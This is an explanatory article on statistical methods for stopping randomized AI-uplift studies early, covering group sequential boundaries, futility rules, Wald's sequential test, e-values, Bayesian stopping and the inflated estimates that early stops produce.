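SAS's software manual *The SEQDESIGN Procedure* works through both designs for four looks and 90% power. In the example of a report marked out of 100, a study with that power needs 170 people if it has a single analysis. With four looks, it needs up to 200 people under a Pocock design and up to 176 under an O'Brien–Fleming design. For each look, the table shows the difference between the arms that stops the study, and the chance that the study has stopped with a significant result by that look if AI really adds 10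 points.

| Look | Pocock: people so far | Points needed | Chance | O'Brien–Fleming: people so far | Points needed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 13.4 | 27% | 44 | 24.4 | 1% |
| 2 | 100 | 9.4 | 58% | 88 | 12.2 | 29% |
| 3 | 150 | 7.7 | 79% | 132 | 8.1 | 70% |
| 4 | 200 | 6.7 | 90% | 176 | 6.1 | 90% |

The maximum sample size is 18% larger than in a fixed design for Pocock and 2% larger for O'Brien–Fleming, before rounding up to equal groups. The average sample size depends on the true effect.

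| True benefit of AI | Single analysis | Pocock, on average | O'Brien–Fleming, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 170 | 195 | 175 |
| 5 points | 170 | 176 | 166 |
| 10 points | 170 | 118 | 132 |
| 15 points | 170 | 74 | 99 |

At the earlier price of $1,000 for each person who writes one report, an O'Brien–Fleming design saves $38,000 on average compared with a single analysis if AI adds 10 points, but costs about $5,000 more if AI has no effect. Pocock's design saves $52,000 if AI adds 10 points and costs $25,000 more if AI has no effect.

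An evaluator who expects a large effect might prefer Pocock's design. Most medical trials use more conservative designs, according to Zhang, partly because early data can be unreliable and unrepresentative. Early data in AI evaluations are likely to have the same flaws, because the first volunteers may be unusually keen on AI and staff are still finding problems with the task. Another drawback of Pocock's design is that, with five looks, a final result of P = 0.03 does not count as significant.

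A few looks at the data provide most of the reduction in average sample size. With O'Brien–Fleming boundaries, 90% power and a true effect of the planned size, two looks reduce the average sample to 85% of a fixed design's, four looks to 77% and five to 75%. Lakens calculates that a similar two-look design for an effect of half a standard deviation needs 149 people on average and at most 172, which is also what a fixed design needs when both figures are rounded up.

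Peto's rule needs no special software. As *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* describes it, researchers stop early only if P is below 0.001 and use the ordinary 5% level in the final analysis. The overall false-positive rate is then slightly above 5%, and early stops are unlikely. The rule suits an evaluator who mainly wants the option to stop if the result is overwhelming.

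### Spending the error rate

The original boundaries assume that interim analyses happen exactly on schedule, which is hard to arrange when participants cancel or graders fall behind. Error spending solves this problem by letting researchers choose a formula for how much of the 5% false positive rate they may have used by the time they have collected any given share of the data.

In an example from Lakens, researchers plan looks after 66, 132 and 198 people, with a threshold of P = 0.0226 at the first look. By then they have data from 76 people, which is 38% of the planned total instead of 33%. The formula therefore raises the first look's threshold to 0.0253 and lowers the second look's from 0.0217 to 0.0204, which keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%.

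Researchers may change the timing or number of interim looks at the data only for reasons unrelated to the results. A team that sees a nearly significant difference and schedules an extra look the following week raises its false-positive rate.

The share of the data also has to be measured as statistical information, which can differ from the share of tasks completed. Suppose the same participants each write ten reports in a parallel design, with the between-person variance of 120 and within-person variance of 280 used earlier. After five reports each, the study has 84% of its final information, so stopping there saves half the task payments with little loss of precision. When researchers randomize tasks instead of people, as METR did in its developer study, half the tasks provide closer to half the information, unless the effect of AI varies widely between people.

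### Stopping for futility

Researchers can also stop a study because it is unlikely to find a benefit. They often base this decision on conditional power, the chance of a significant final result given the data so far. Conditional power depends heavily on what they assume about the remaining participants.

Suppose the 170-person report study has collected half its data and the two arms have the same average score. If AI really adds 10 points, the study has about a 32% chance of ending with a significant benefit. If AI adds 5 points, the chance is about 5%, and if AI adds nothing, it is well under 1%. Lakens warns that the effect researchers originally expected may be too optimistic for this calculation, and that the effect observed so far is too uncertain. One compromise is to update the expected effect using the interim data.

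A simple futility rule is to stop halfway if the AI arm is not ahead. If AI has no effect, this rule stops half of studies and reduces the average sample from 170 to about 128. If AI adds 10 points, it stops only about 1%. Researchers can make the rule binding or leave themselves free to continue. Lakens recommends leaving it non-binding and setting the boundaries for a significant benefit without assuming that researchers will follow it.

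This rule is a poor choice for misuse studies. If the two arms were level after 85 people, the 95% interval would still extend to a benefit of about 8.5 points, and a benefit that large might be dangerous. A safety evaluator should stop only when the data rule out the smallest effect of concern, and should decide in advance what risk of wrongly ruling it out is acceptable. Researchers can spread that risk across interim analyses in the same way as the risk of a false positive.

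The choice of stopping boundary can decide whether a study continues. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalyzed a completed trial of treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. With a Pocock-type design, researchers would have stopped for futility after 335 of the 503 planned events (such as the cancer progressing). With an O'Brien–Fleming-type design, they would have continued past the second look. The estimated reduction in risk was nearly the same at the two looks, 12% and 13%.

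### Testing after every participant

Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that allows a decision after every observation. His work was considered useful enough to the war effort that he could not publish it until later. The sequential probability ratio test compares two specific hypotheses:

ratio = probability of the data if AI has the planned effect / probability of the data if AI has no effect

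Researchers stop and conclude that AI works if the ratio reaches an upper limit, stop and conclude that it does not if the ratio falls to a lower limit, and otherwise test another person. Wald's approximate limits are:

upper limit = power / false positive rate

lower limit = (1 − power) / (1 − false positive rate)

For 80% power and a 5% false positive rate in one direction, the limits are 16 and 0.21.

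Suppose 20% of novices are known to complete a task without AI, and researchers want to know whether AI raises the rate to 40%. Each success with AI multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.4/0.2, or 2, and each failure multiplies it by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The study would end if the first four participants succeeded or the first six failed. By Wald's approximation, the test needs 18 people on average if the rate with AI is 40% and 15 if it is 20%, compared with roughly 30 to 35 for a test of fixed size.

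This test has the smallest average sample under either hypothesis of any sequential test with the same error rates, according to the teaching notes *Early Stopping*. But a single study can run much longer than average, especially if the true rate lies between the two hypotheses. *Early Stopping* also describes the test as impractical when results take months to arrive or when researchers cannot stop at any moment. An uplift study usually also has to estimate the success rate without AI, so it needs more people than this example.

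### Stopping at any time

Wald's test has fixed rules for ending a study. Anytime-valid methods let researchers stop whenever they like, including when money runs out, or continue if they get more funding. Spotify explains in a guide to online experiments that analysts can check results as often as they want with these methods, without a schedule.

Many of these methods use e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if AI has no effect, whatever rule researchers use to decide when to stop. It works like the balance of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that AI has no effect. If that claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavorable, and the balance has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20.

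The ratio in the novice example is an e-value. If AI has no effect, the average multiplier per person is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1. After seven successes among 14 people, the e-value is 2⁷ × 0.75⁷, or about 17. If the next person succeeds, it rises to 34, which is above the threshold of 20 for the 5% level, so researchers can stop and report a benefit. If the next person fails, it falls to 13 and they can continue.

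A confidence sequence does the same for estimates. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true effect. One common version extends this many standard errors to either side of the estimate:

√[(1 + 1/r) × (ln(1 + r) + 2 ln 20)]

Here, r is the number of people so far divided by a constant that researchers choose in advance. The result is smallest, at about 3.03, when r is about 8, so researchers can set the constant to make the interval narrowest at the sample size they expect to reach.

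The freedom to stop at any time requires a larger sample. With 63 people per arm, the ordinary interval in the report example extends 7.0 points either side of the estimate, while the confidence sequence extends 10.8. The confidence sequence needs about 2.4 times as many people to be as narrow as the ordinary interval. A group sequential design is therefore better for most evaluations that rely on scarce experts, since researchers can usually agree in advance on two or three looks at the data. Anytime-valid methods are more useful in a large company rollout, where data arrive every day and managers may end the experiment without warning.

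### Bayesian stopping rules

Bayesian researchers may stop collecting data when the evidence favors one hypothesis over another strongly enough. They usually measure the strength of the evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how well the two hypotheses predicted the data. Many argue that they do not need to correct for checking the data repeatedly, because the same data support the same conclusion whatever rule they used to stop.

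Critics reply that people who act on the results still care how often they will be misled. Lakens lists as a common misunderstanding the belief that claims based on Bayes factors need no error control. How often people are misled depends on the stopping rule. If "no effect" means an effect of exactly zero and the model has no other unknown quantities, the Bayes factor is an e-value. Stopping when it reaches 20 then gives a false positive rate of at most 5%, but stopping at 3 may give up to 33%. If researchers start by treating all effects as equally plausible and stop when the central 95% credible interval excludes zero, they are in effect repeating the ordinary test, with the same 14% error rate after five looks.

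A Bayesian can answer that effects are rarely exactly zero, and that the stated probabilities are right on average if the initial assumptions are right. This defense is reasonable for a team making its own decision, but less convincing when an evaluator and an AI developer disagree about the assumptions, so the evaluator should simulate the study and report how often it would give a false alarm.

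Bayesian studies also need a maximum size. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) notes that without one, a study too small for its question may run indefinitely. If researchers set the maximum too low, the studies that stop before reaching it are mostly those in which chance exaggerated the effect. A systematic review cited in *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs* (2026) found that fully Bayesian sample-size planning was rare in randomized clinical trials.

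### Re-estimating the sample size

Researchers can also use the data collected midway to check their assumptions, without testing whether AI has an effect. Suppose they planned the report study for 80% power, assuming a standard deviation of 20 points, but the scores so far have a standard deviation of 25. The study then needs 99 people per arm instead of 63. With only 63, its power would be about 61%.

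They can do this without knowing who had AI. The standard deviation of all the scores together will be slightly too high, because it includes the difference between the arms. In this example, a true benefit of 10 points raises it from 25 to 25.5 and the estimated requirement from 99 to 103, a small increase in exchange for keeping the results hidden. Because the researchers do not see the effect, this kind of adjustment hardly changes the false positive rate. Adding participants because the effect looks promising does change it, unless researchers use an adaptive design that allows for the decision.

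After 63 people, the midway estimate of the standard deviation is typically off by about 9%, which makes the estimated sample size off by about 18%. Researchers should therefore set a maximum sample size in advance and be reluctant to shrink the study.

For pass/fail outcomes, Zhang suggests recruiting until the standard error is small enough, rather than until the study reaches a fixed size. This protects the power to detect a given difference in percentage points, but it can leave a study too small to detect a given ratio. In the Active Site trial, the low completion rate in the control arm made the estimated difference more precise than planned, so this rule would not have led to more recruitment. But detecting a doubling of the completion rate takes about 320 people per arm at the actual control rate of 6.6%, compared with about 86 at the expected rate of 18.8%. Researchers who want to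 detect a doubling also need to update their estimate of the baseline rate.

### When an evaluation can stop early

Early stopping saves money only if some participants have not yet started when the result becomes clear. The number of people who join too late to be useful is roughly:

overrun = people starting per week × weeks from a person's start to a graded result

Suppose the O'Brien–Fleming report study recruits ten people a week and takes three weeks to collect and grade each report. By the time researchers have results for the 132 people in the third look, another 30 have started. Stopping then saves 14 of the 176 places instead of 44. If software grades the work on the same day, the study saves nearly all 44 places and ends about four weeks earlier than it would with full recruitment. The time saved may matter more than the money if the result is meant to inform a release decision.

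A medical trial described in PANDA's *Group Sequential Design (GSD)* had one interim look, at the first 150 people to complete 60 days of follow-up. Researchers had already enrolled 198 people when they cut the planned total from 300 to 210, so from then on, stopping early could reduce enrollment by at most 12 people.

Researchers can pause recruitment while graders catch up, though participants may lose interest or the provider may change the model. They can also use a faster measure to inform interim decisions. *A cautious use of auxiliary outcomes for decision-making in randomized clinical trials* (2025) considers a brain cancer trial in which survival at 18 months is the main outcome and tumor response is available sooner. Better predictions of the final result make researchers less likely to abandon a treatment that works. Researchers evaluating AI could similarly use automated grades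 to decide whether continuing is futile, but still require human grades before declaring a benefit, because an automated grader that favors AI-written text could lead them to stop the study for a benefit that does not exist.

The Active Site trial could not have gained much from sequential testing, because it randomized everyone at once, after its organizers had prepared the laboratory and committed most of the money. Stopping halfway would have saved some staff time and materials, but it would have counted slower participants as failures.

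Short studies of crowd workers meet the conditions more easily, but their participants cost so little that stopping early may not save enough money to justify the extra planning. Sequential testing best suits studies that recruit expensive professionals a few at a time and score a day's work automatically.

Someone outside the research team should run the interim analyses. *Don't Forget the Psychology in Analyses of Psychological Data* argues for keeping research staff unaware of the results by automating the analysis or giving it to an independent analyst. In an AI evaluation, staff who knew that the AI group was narrowly ahead might give its next participants a little more help.

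### Few examples with AI

Studies of people working with AI seem to rarely use formal rules for stopping once the effect is clear. Microsoft's Copilot experiment ended early because the control group wanted access to Copilot, not because the results had crossed a stopping boundary. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for stopping rules based on data quality, such as dropout or suspiciously fast answers, but none of its 33 guidelines covers interim tests of the treatment effect.

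*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* makes more modest use of interim data. The trial plans an analysis six months after the first medical practice is randomized. Researchers will step in if practices average fewer than five recordings a month, if setup is incomplete, or if differences in the use of diagnostic tests threaten patient safety. A similar rule might have prompted Microsoft to send its reminder emails about Copilot sooner.

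*Group Sequential Designs Applied in Psychological Research* (Weigl and Ponocny, 2020) applied a two-look design to existing survey data on how positively 88 women and 88 men rated their lives. After half the responses, the difference was 0.58 standard deviations, with P = 0.008, below the threshold of 0.015, so the study could have stopped at 88 people instead of 176.

This demonstration used data the researchers already had, and another sample might not have crossed the boundary. In the two-look designs Lakens describes, if the true effect is the planned size, the study stops halfway 60% of the time with a Pocock-type boundary and 25% of the time with an O'Brien–Fleming-type one. A planner should therefore budget for the maximum sample.

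### Inflated estimates

A study that stops early usually overstates the effect, because it is more likely to stop when chance has made the difference look large. In the Pocock version of the report study, the arms must differ by at least 13.4 points at the first look for the study to stop. If AI really adds 10 points, every study that stops there in AI's favor overstates the benefit, and their estimates average about 17 points. If AI really adds 5 points, 7% of studies stop at the first look, and their estimates average about 16 points, more than three times the true effect.

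O'Brien–Fleming boundaries reduce overestimation from early stopping because they rarely allow a study to stop when it has little data. Even so, when the true benefit is 10 points, studies that stop at the second look report an average benefit of about 15 points.

Sequential studies that continue to the end tend to report smaller effects than those that stop early. Lakens explains that a meta-analysis of both can still be accurate, because the smaller effects offset the larger ones and the studies that stop early get less weight for having fewer participants. This correction fails if researchers publish only the early successes. Lakens recommends reporting an estimate adjusted for early stopping where software allows it, along with the unadjusted estimate for use in later meta-analyses.

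A company deciding whether to buy an AI assistant may only need to know that it helps. A safety team comparing an effect with a danger threshold needs to know how large the effect is, so it should set a minimum sample large enough to measure the effect and not allow the study to stop before reaching it.

### When the model changes between looks

A sequential study assumes that later participants provide more evidence about the same effect, but they may not if the provider updates the model between interim analyses. Suppose the first 50 people in the AI arm use a model that adds 4 points and the next 50 use one that adds 14. The study may stop because of a pooled benefit of about 9 points, which is larger than the first model's effect.

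If researchers cannot keep the same model version for the whole study, they can treat the new model as a separate arm, with controls from the same period. They also need to divide the study's allowed false-positive rate between the models, because each model they test adds another chance of a false positive.

Switching models because the interim results are disappointing is especially risky. If researchers keep the old data, the planned boundaries no longer guarantee a 5% error rate, because the treatment changed in response to the results. If they discard the old data and report only the new model, readers cannot tell how many attempts came before the success. Researchers should specify in advance what they will do if a new version appears, and they should report every model they tested.
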